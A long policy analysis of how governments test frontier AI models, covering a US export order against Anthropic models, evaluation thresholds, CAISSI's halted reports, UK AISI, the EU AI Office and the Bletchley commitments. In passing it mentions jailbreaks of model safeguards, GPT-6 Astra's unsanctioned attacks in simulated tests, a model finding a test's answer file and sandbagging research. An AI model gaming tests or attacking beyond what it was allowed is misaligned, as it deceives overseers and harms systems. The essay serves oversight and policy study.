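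Anthropic has a clear interest in this version of events, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so there is no rival account. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government took a product away from a very large number of people because of an ability they could get elsewhere. Export controls are also a strange tool for this. As written, the order barred a French hospital's security team from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

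The European Commission has powers designed for this purpose. It can restrict or recall a model, and it can ask a provider under Article 93 of the AI Act to reduce a model's risks if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The AI Office may hold a structured discussion with the provider first, which would give a company more chance to answer than Anthropic had but would be slow in an emergency. The Commission had not publicly used any of these measures by early December. Britain has no equivalent power, and UK AISI can only advise.

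### Why the threshold should come before the test

OpenAI had a risk scale before it tested GPT-5.6. In its system card, *GPT-5.6*, the company treats the model as "High" for cyber and for biological and chemical risk, but below the top level, "Critical". The government had no public scale. It may have been right to be stricter than OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell which result worried it or what would have satisfied it.

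Officials who choose a threshold after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. If a harmless model takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An official who dislikes the developer can therefore probably find a reason to act, while one who likes the developer can point to the other results. Both may be honest, because people easily convince themselves that the result they noticed was the important one.

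A usable threshold also has to include the number of attempts. For example, a government might restrict any model that breaks into a certain cyber range in at least three of ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, this rule would restrict a model with a true success rate of 50% about 95% of the time, but a model with a 30% rate only 62% of the time. It would also wrongly restrict a model with a 10% rate 7% of the time. With 40 attempts and a threshold of eight successes, those last two figures would be about 94% for the 30% model and 4% for the 10% model. At Zero Energy's higher cost of $429 an attempt, the 40 attempts would cost about $17,000, which is very little compared with the harm from a wrong decision.

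Thresholds for safeguards are harder to write because every developer's safeguards have some holes. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. Officials could have checked that before the order by giving the same prompts to older models.

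The proposal comes from companies that would benefit from a high bar for government action. Its first criterion, like uplift trials that compare each model only with the one before it, can also miss danger that builds up in small steps. A government would need to add a fixed level of capability that counts as serious regardless of what else is on the market.

There are good objections to fixed thresholds: models outgrow tests quickly, dangers appear that nobody wrote a test for, and a developer that knows the exact line can train its model to stay just below it. The last objection supports keeping the threshold classified, as Executive Order 14409 does. But under the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer can't opt out of being assessed and may never learn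 the result. A company can hardly plan a release around a limit it doesn't know, and nobody outside the government can check that it applies the same limit to everyone.

The government could describe the limit publicly and keep the test tasks secret. It might announce that it will seek restrictions on any model that can take over a defended company network unaided in more than a fifth of attempts. It could keep an emergency power for dangers the rule didn't cover, provided officials gave written reasons and a court or another body reviewed them quickly. Anthropic would apparently accept something like this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the June order but supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

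### The halt on public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises that report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISSI was to continue testing and sharing results inside the government. The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons.

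CAISSI still publishes some of its research, although in November the Associated Press report on ABC News described it as having stopped. NIST's list of the centre's work shows that since June it has published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the joint British and American report on Kimi K3, the guidance on incidents and the draft on uplift. It lists no assessment of a new American model in that time. Someone who read only these reports could easily conclude that Chinese models are the main danger, even though the Kimi K3 report found that American models were better at hacking.

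The halt may have changed less for American models than the reaction to it suggests. The last full pre-release report on an American model under the American centre's name seems to be the one on OpenAI's o1, which it tested jointly with UK AISI in December 2024. The public mainly lost the reports that CAISSI might have written about Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and the models that followed.

Some information about Chinese models has disappeared too. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the findings where appropriate. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the latest evaluations no longer included this analysis.

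The administration has also withheld the rules for the tests. It declared the voluntary testing framework final in August but did not release the document, the measurements or the starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

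### What needs to stay secret

Some secrecy is clearly justified. Describing a working jailbreak or an unfixed software flaw helps attackers immediately, and a published weapons question can end up in the next model's training data. Even a score alone may help an attacker choose a model. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted several of the administration's security concerns, including the theft of American technology and attempts by hostile states to poison a model's training data. But in *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe models.

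The scientific argument for openness is that testers make mistakes and outsiders find them. For example, other researchers who re-examined the notebooks from the Active Site laboratory trial came to a different view of why participants had failed. Nobody outside the government could do the same for a classified test. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises a related concern about fairness, because people find it hard to contest a decision when they can't see how officials reached it.

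The two arguments are mostly about different information. Attackers want the prompt, the exploit or the recipe, while scientists judging a result need the score, the number of attempts, the exact model version, the settings and the range of uncertainty. A government can usually publish what the scientists need once the model is released or the flaw is fixed. Weapons tests are harder because revealing which model is best at planning an attack is itself dangerous. Security-cleared specialists from outside the testing team could review that work instead. The June instruction, as reported, covered all of CAISI's model reports and made no such distinction.

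UK AISI's practice is close to this. Its index includes results, many of them unflattering, on named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. In 2026 it published accounts of the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations and its own failure in July. It keeps the details of its high-risk weapons tests private.

But UK AISI also decides which results to publish, and outsiders can't see how many it leaves out. It had tested 16 models by the end of its first year, in November 2024, yet the index lists no report with a model's name in the title before that month. Medical researchers dealt with a similar problem by registering trials before they began. UK AISI could keep a public register of its evaluations, adding each one when it starts and giving a short reason if the result stays secret. If an unreleased model's existence is confidential, the entry could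 appear on the day the model is released.

### Who the American testers answer to

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISSI, and removed him within days. Khanna's letter says that Burns held the job for four days and that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". But in the department's account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department decided to move in a different direction.

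The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official told ExecutiveGov that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still doing the job alongside his own.

This shows that political officials can decide who leads the centre and what it publishes, and can change their minds very quickly. None of it is evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but a director who knows officials have this power has a reason to consider how ministers or presidential advisers will receive a finding before deciding how to word it.

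Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, so the claim is hard to check, though it fits the earlier Reuters report about three senior staff. Critics in the AP story worry that the administration could politicise decisions about cyber attacks and biological weapons, or tone down findings to please the technology industry.

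Others told the agency that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, since a president's staff can get a company to negotiate within days, as they did with GPT-5.6, and a warning from a small unit inside NIST might otherwise go unread. But CAISSI already had that influence in June, when its staff still reported through the Commerce Department, and its budget had not risen by mid-November. The risks are clearer than the benefits. The cyber director's office, which helped to arrange the limits on GPT-5.6, is led by one of the officials who stopped the public reports. Because the new arrangement is informal, it may also leave no record of who asked for a change. A formal reporting line to the White House, with written instructions, would keep most of the influence and remove some of the danger.

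### The NSA as author and judge

The NSA both helps to write the classified cyber test and decides which models cross its threshold. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, argues that this leaves no outsider to catch errors. The NSA is very good at cyber attack, but that doesn't prevent the ordinary mistakes of AI testing, such as a faulty tool that makes every run fail or a model that finds the answer file. An agency that helped to write a test is also badly placed to notice if the test measures the wrong thing.

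Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres. These are private non-profit or university organisations that work mainly for the government under long contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They would examine the evaluation standards, and government agencies would still make the final decision, as in FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models.

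The assessors would be independent of the developers, which is useful, but much less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. That department would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. They would probably catch technical errors but would be less likely to object if the NSA wanted to keep a model's hacking ability secret for its own use. Liu accepts that another layer takes time and money but thinks this is manageable because the contracts already exist. With a review window of at most 30 days, the assessors would do better to check the test once, before any model arrives, and then audit a sample of the decisions.

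### UK AISI and the companies it tests

British ministers could interfere with UK AISI in the same way, since it is part of a government department, but it depends more immediately on the developers. During the 2025 biology work, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policies and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts and built special configurations for the tests. Most of this help would be hard to specify in a law, and OpenAI could stop providing it without breaking any law.

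The public evidence suggests that the institute has not softened its findings in return, at least for OpenAI. UK AISI published the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in the spring and damaging results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and in November OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release. An institute trying above all to please OpenAI would not have published the September report. Pressure could still have effects that leave no trace, such as a delayed report, a gentler headline or a decision not to test something.

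Developers also benefit from government testing because it gives them credibility. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it cited tests of its safeguards by UK AISI and the American government. A company that wants this credibility has a reason to let an institute do real work, which gives the institute some bargaining power. But the public may take "tested by the government" to mean "approved by the government", an assurance UK AISI has always refused to give.

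The American centre may be heading for the same kind of dependence. After the June order, Anthropic offered government testers earlier access, a significant amount of free computing and technical staff to work beside them. These would improve the tests, but they would also give the government more to lose if it fell out with Anthropic.

### Does the state need its own testers?

Private evaluators have gained a great deal of access in the past few months, so a government could reasonably ask why it should run tests at all. People who want a public institute need to defend four claims:

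1. Someone outside the company has to test the most capable models.
2. Private evaluators can't do all of that testing.
3. A government needs its own experts if it is to act sensibly on the results.
4. A public institute would be free to report what it found.

The need for outside testing is well established, since CAISI and UK AISI both found serious flaws that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI also writes that outside experts help it spot problems it might otherwise miss.

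Private evaluators may be able to do the work. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements for METR and three other evaluators to work inside the company. The agreements let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. No government institute is publicly known to have staff inside a developer on these terms. METR is probably ahead of any government in assessing how much AI is speeding up a company's research and how well the company monitors its own agents.

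These private evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it, and the redactions can matter, as they did in METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. But government testers also need the companies' consent in Britain, and mostly do in the United States, so these limits are a weakness of voluntary access more than of private evaluators. A law could give METR the same rights as a public body.

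Private evaluators can't easily get secret knowledge. This matters most for nuclear weapons and for parts of the biological and chemical work. It matters much less for autonomy and deception, where the leading methods are public. Even for secret subjects, the state doesn't have to employ the testers directly, because the federally funded centres have their own staff with security clearances. The second claim therefore holds for weapons tests but is doubtful for much of the rest.

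The auditors promised under the White House accord of September 2026 are a weaker substitute. Six companies have until 31 December to hire them, according to Reuters, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before the standards are set. Auditors normally check whether a company follows its procedures, not what its model can do. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under detailed legal rules and face penalties for failure. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the accord.

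The best argument for public testing capacity is that the government will act on somebody's evidence whether or not it has its own testers. In June it acted on a report from Amazon. To decide whether that report showed a new danger, someone had to run the same prompts on older models and understand the output. A competent team could have done this in perhaps a day or two. A government without such people has to believe either the company that raised the alarm or the company that denies it, and the two may be competitors or business partners with their own interests. Hiring METR for the task would help, but officials would still need to know which question to ask and what to do when evaluators disagreed.

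Yet the government already had CAISSI in June, and it is not publicly known whether anyone there checked the Amazon report before the order went out. Employing experts achieves little if officials decide without consulting them, so a rule on releases should require the experts' written assessment before any release is restricted, except in a real emergency.

The claim that a public institute would report freely is the weakest of the four. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. CAISI tests American models, but it has published no assessments of them since June, and it sets no binding standards. Americans can currently learn more about how dangerous American models are from METR, UK AISI and the developers than from the US government. UK AISI is much more open, but mainly because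 its ministers and staff have chosen to be, and a future government could choose differently.

Sceptics of public testing can fairly conclude that a large state institute is a poor investment if politicians can silence it at will. Any arrangement in which the government holds the only copy of the results has the same weakness, even if contractors do the testing. A legislature could reduce the risk at little expense by giving the institute's director a fixed term, requiring a public summary of every evaluation within a set time of the model's release, and making officials who withhold a summary explain why to a committee with security clearances. It could also give at least one private evaluator a legal right of access to the same models, so that the institute's staff would know that someone else might publish a danger they played down.

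## What governments promised at Bletchley and what they have built

Governments agreed to two texts at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. All the countries present accepted the first, which barely mentions testing by governments. A smaller group accepted the second, which is mostly about testing but contains few firm promises.

### The two texts

Twenty-eight countries, including China and India, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. They expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and "unintended issues of control", and gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Only one phrase, in a list of what the governments' policies would include, covers their own part in testing: "developing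 relevant public sector capability and scientific research". They set no date or size for this capability and did not specify what it should be able to do.

The second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is the British chair's statement of what participants agreed at a session on 2 November. Ten countries took part (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US), along with the European Union and ten companies, but China and India did not. The governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing". They also recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after deployment. This is weaker than a promise to run their own tests, because a government could fulfil that role by having a private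 evaluator do the work.

The rest of the statement is mostly about cooperation. Governments "plan to" share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they can do so safely. They would also look into exchanging staff and work towards shared standards "in due course".

Only Britain promised something specific. It had just launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. Britain also promised to help other countries build their own testing capability. The American plan was vaguer. Vice President Kamala Harris said the new US institute would put NIST's existing framework for managing AI risks into practice, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

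Despite that headline, Axios described the agreement as non-binding. The companies recognised the importance of working with governments on testing, but did not promise in the statement to give any government a model before release. A UK government press release fairly called the investment in public testing a "shared ambition". The words "depending on their circumstances" would let a government that had built nothing by December 2026 argue that it had kept its word.

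A better standard is the aim British prime minister Rishi Sunak gave at the end of the summit. He said that until then only the companies had tested their new models, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

The Seoul summit in May 2024 changed the promise more than any other summit after Bletchley. Governments there issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, which led to a permanent network of testing bodies six months later. The summits in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026 seem to have added nothing to governments' promises about running tests themselves.

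### Results by December 2026

Eleven governments, counting the EU as one, backed the testing statement. Only two of them, the British and American governments, are clearly known to have tested frontier models before release. In the table, "none reported" means there is no public account of such a test, though an institute may have done one confidentially.

| Signatory | Joined testing statement | Testing body | Tested an unreleased frontier model | Domains tested | Published |
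|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | UK AISI | Yes | Chemical and biological, cyber, autonomy, deception | Many results on named models, few details on weapons |
| US | Yes | CAISSI, with other agencies | Yes | CBRN (nuclear tests by NNSA), cyber, autonomy | Results on Chinese models; none on new American models since June 2026 |
| EU | Yes | AI Office; ENISA for cybersecurity | Unclear | Cyber; CBRN tests in development | Part of a joint exercise |
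| Japan | Yes | AI Safety Institute | None reported | None reported | Joint guidance |
| Singapore | Yes | AI Safety Institute | None reported | None reported | Joint guidance, advice on testing whole systems |
| South Korea | Yes | AI Safety Institute | None reported | None reported | Joint guidance |
| Canada | Yes | AI Safety Institute | None reported | None reported | Joint guidance, advice on reporting results |
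| Australia | Yes | AI Safety Institute | None reported | None reported | Joint guidance, advice on containment |
| France | Yes | INESIA | None reported | None reported | Joint guidance, advice on priorities |
| Germany | Yes | No separate AI institute; BSI for cybersecurity | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| India | No | AI Safety Institute, announced in 2025 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
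| China | No | No single national institute | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Most of the governments therefore invested in some public capability, as they had planned. But under the 2023 wording, an institute with a few researchers and a website counts, and such an institute can't replace a developer's own tests.

Britain met its milestone. Its institute was running pre-deployment evaluations by February 2024 and had tested 16 models by that November. It has since published work in all four areas of testing, but that work does not cover the nuclear part of CBRN.

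The statement's duty to arrange outside tests of domestic models falls mainly on the United States, where most of the leading developers are. All five developers with CAISI testing agreements in May 2026 had been at Bletchley. Three other American participants, Amazon Web Services, Meta and Inflection AI, had no such agreements. The American government has done more testing than any other signatory except perhaps Britain, but it has told the public much less about the results.

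### The first joint tests

The British and American institutes began with joint pre-deployment evaluations, publishing one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biological and cyber capabilities and software and AI development, an early measure of autonomy. They also tried to bypass Claude's safeguards and mostly succeeded with jailbreaks that were already public. Both models are now well behind the frontier, so the scores are only of historical interest.

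The tests did show that two governments could work on the same unreleased model and publish the results within weeks of its release. They have since cooperated on testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Bletchley statement gives the main responsibility for testing to the country where a model is developed, but China never joined it, so no government had accepted that responsibility for Chinese models. Britain and the United States still tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot, its Chinese developer, published the weights.

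Yet two months later the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute. The 2023 statement had no procedure for a disagreement like that, and a non-binding text probably could not have had one.

### The European Union's testing arrangements

The AI Office has legal powers over access that Britain lacks, but it buys much of its technical work from outside. Its €9.08 million tender for help with AI safety had six lots. Five covered particular dangers: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

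The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) sets out three years of work. With the AI Office, the group will describe ways AI could help someone make a weapon, propose thresholds, assemble tests for each scenario, and red-team frontier models. SecureBio and SaferAI are partners, and GovAI is among the subcontractors.

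This is a sensible way to get specialists whom the AI Office has struggled to hire, but it means that the same few organisations now work for several governments. SecureBio (2026) describes the EU work as its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the American centre. It also worked with UK AISI on rebuilding biological tools. If SecureBio overlooks a route to misuse, the US, the UK and the EU could all miss it. Contractors may also have ties to developers. FAR.AI, for example, did its sandbagging research with both Anthropic and UK AISI. The Commission should publish such connections, though this one doesn't make FAR.AI's judgement unsound.

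On cyber attack, the EU's first known access to the strongest models went to its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, not the AI Office, and took a long time to get. In the spring, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

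Anthropic then decided to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early use of Mythos, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA did not yet have access, following the American export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was testing both models in September.

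By then Anthropic's selected partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, so ENISA's work on it was not a pre-deployment evaluation. It is unclear whether ENISA received GPT-6 Astra before its release. ENISA seems to have received Mythos 5 as an invited partner, without the Commission using its powers under the AI Act. An invitation is a weak basis for testing because the company can choose not to repeat it.

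The Commission's new action plan also includes a dedicated EU capacity to assess frontier models for cyber risks before they reach the market, according to the security site Breached.Company (2026). The AI Office is also studying embedded evaluations, in which outside experts get access like an employee's for an extended period. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the Commission asked experts to propose who should qualify, what they should see and when a company could remove material from their reports. It will discuss the answers at a workshop in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have already negotiated terms on these questions with METR and others, and those terms may become the norm before the Commission has a view.

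### The other signatories

Germany agreed to the testing statement but relies mainly on the EU to test frontier models. Its cybersecurity office, the BSI, held talks with Anthropic about Mythos this spring. The talks gave the BSI useful information about how the model worked but no chance to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI was the only European agency to confirm such talks.

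France is a more awkward case because it has a leading developer, Mistral AI, which attended the Bletchley session. The statement gives France a role in ensuring that someone outside the company tests Mistral's frontier models. France's national institute, INESIA, has published advice on evaluation but no test of an unreleased Mistral model. It is debatable whether Mistral's models are close enough to the frontier to need one.

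Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia have institutes that contribute to international work on testing methods. None has publicly reported testing an unreleased frontier model. Few such models come from these countries, so their institutes would need a foreign company to volunteer one. A company that already hosts British and American testers has little reason to add five more teams.

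India and China accepted only the Declaration, so their only promise about testing is its one phrase on public-sector capability. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator before releasing them. The regulator mainly checks what the chatbots say, especially about politics, and its review would not show whether a model could break into a network.

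### An international network without "safety" in its name

The institutes' main forum is the International Network (NAAIMES). Ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their mission statement described the launch as the start of "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The members are nearly the same governments that backed the testing statement, except that Germany and Italy take part only through the EU and Kenya is also a member.

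In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members took the present name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from their own institutes' names, while Singapore, Canada and Australia have kept it. The new name fairly describes what the network does, because it has always been better at comparing methods than at deciding whether a model is safe.

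The members practise by running tests together. They published the results of their third joint exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). An institute without early access to new models can learn a good deal from these exercises, such as how to keep an agent running and when to distrust an automatic marker, but they do not replace testing those models before release.

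In February 2026 the network listed eight points on which its members agreed. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they include setting a clear objective, describing methods so that others can repeat them, reporting uncertainty, and checking the quality of results even when money is short. These are normal standards in experimental science. The members had not agreed on several questions that matter more to a government, including what to share and whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm.

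Their first detailed guidance, published in July, covers only automated tests. NAAIMES leaves out red teaming, propensity tests, expert assessment and trials of human uplift, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. A new institute that followed it could run a respectable set of science questions, but it would need to learn from UK AISI or a private evaluator how to run a cyber range, a laboratory trial or a sabotage scenario.

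The intended readers have also changed. In 2023 governments talked about building their own capability. The 2026 guidance is for "third-party evaluators", including private ones that test models for businesses. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) recommends the guidance to organisations that assess models for governments or companies. Good private testers are useful to governments too, but helping those testers is a different project from the one Sunak described.

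The network's next guidance should be more relevant. After meeting in Seoul in July, its members said they would pay particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What stops governments sharing results

In 2023 the governments planned to share results with countries where a model would be deployed. Developers release most closed models across much of the world, so following this plan literally would mean sending results to dozens of governments. No public evidence suggests that anyone does this. UK AISI passes sensitive findings to allied governments, and other governments have to rely on what it publishes.

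Canada's institute has written the clearest account of the legitimate obstacles to sharing information about tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry department (ISED), lists three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding: dangerous questions about weapons and hacking, records of successful jailbreaks, and any test questions that could end up in a model's training data. Developers can also use a published sample to generate similar questions for training, so evaluators have to keep a large share of each test private.

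ISED proposes separate versions of a report for different readers. The public would get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as other members of the network, could get more sensitive details, and the developer could get everything it needs to fix the problem. When testers can't share a set of questions even with each other, they can explain how they wrote and checked the questions and supply a few invented examples. A Canadian official could then judge a British biology result reasonably well without seeing the real questions.

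These rules would solve the scientific part of the problem, but they would not remove the commercial and political obstacles, which are harder. A developer may have given testers its model on condition that they keep the details secret. Intelligence agencies classify some results, including those of the American cyber benchmark. A government that owns the information can also decide not to share it. The American export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied, on its face, to British government testers too. When CAISSI paused its public reports that month, foreign governments without a private channel to it lost access to the same information as the public.

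### What smaller states should do

A country with twenty testers can't copy UK AISI. It can specialise, pool its work with others, or rely on their results.

*Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers a similar choice for UK AISI and the EU AI Office. It sorts possible joint work into four levels (full collaboration, coordination, communication and separation) and suggests that the two bodies could gain most from collaborating on standards and international engagement. The same approach suits smaller institutes, because the best level depends on the task.

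Pooling saves the most money on things that are expensive to build and that every country needs in the same form, such as cyber ranges and long timed tasks. It also limits the burden on developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute with access to a model had a 2% chance a year of leaking it. With ten institutes, the chance of a leak each year would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A developer asked to admit ten governments will make a similar calculation, and would be right to.

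The argument against pooling everything is that separate teams catch each other's mistakes. If one institute has a 60% chance of bringing out a dangerous skill, there is an 84% chance that at least one of two such institutes will do so if they work independently (1 − 0.4²). If both use the same tests and software, the second adds very little. Two or three strong teams with different tests would therefore be more useful than a single world institute or ten weak ones. Britain and the United States come close to this now, and the EU could add a third strong team if it builds the capacity it has planned.

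Smaller states can then specialise in what those teams are likely to neglect, such as how models behave in languages other than English. The network's members agree that safeguards may work differently in different languages and cultures, and an institute in Nairobi or Seoul is better placed than one in London to find out whether a model that refuses a request in English will answer it in Swahili or Korean. The tester needs only the public product, so a small institute can start on the day of release without asking permission. Singapore has chosen another speciality. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* deals with testing a complete system in the setting where people will use it, which depends less on early access to the underlying model.

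Relying on others' results is unavoidable for nuclear weapons and sensible for much else, but it leaves a country exposed to its supplier's politics. Britain, which has the best-known institute in the world, lost access to new American models for 17 days in September. A country that depended on British results would have been cut off too, despite having no part in the dispute. It is safer to have two suppliers and a few staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. They would ask which version of the model the testers had, how many attempts they allowed and whether the safeguards were on. After release, they could repeat a few of the harmless tests to check the published scores.

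INESIA advises institutes with little money to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. Most small states can't stop a foreign company from releasing a model, but they can decide whether their hospitals should install security fixes faster, whether civil servants may use the model and whether to warn laboratories that sell DNA. Results that arrive a week after release are still useful for those decisions if someone in the government can understand them.
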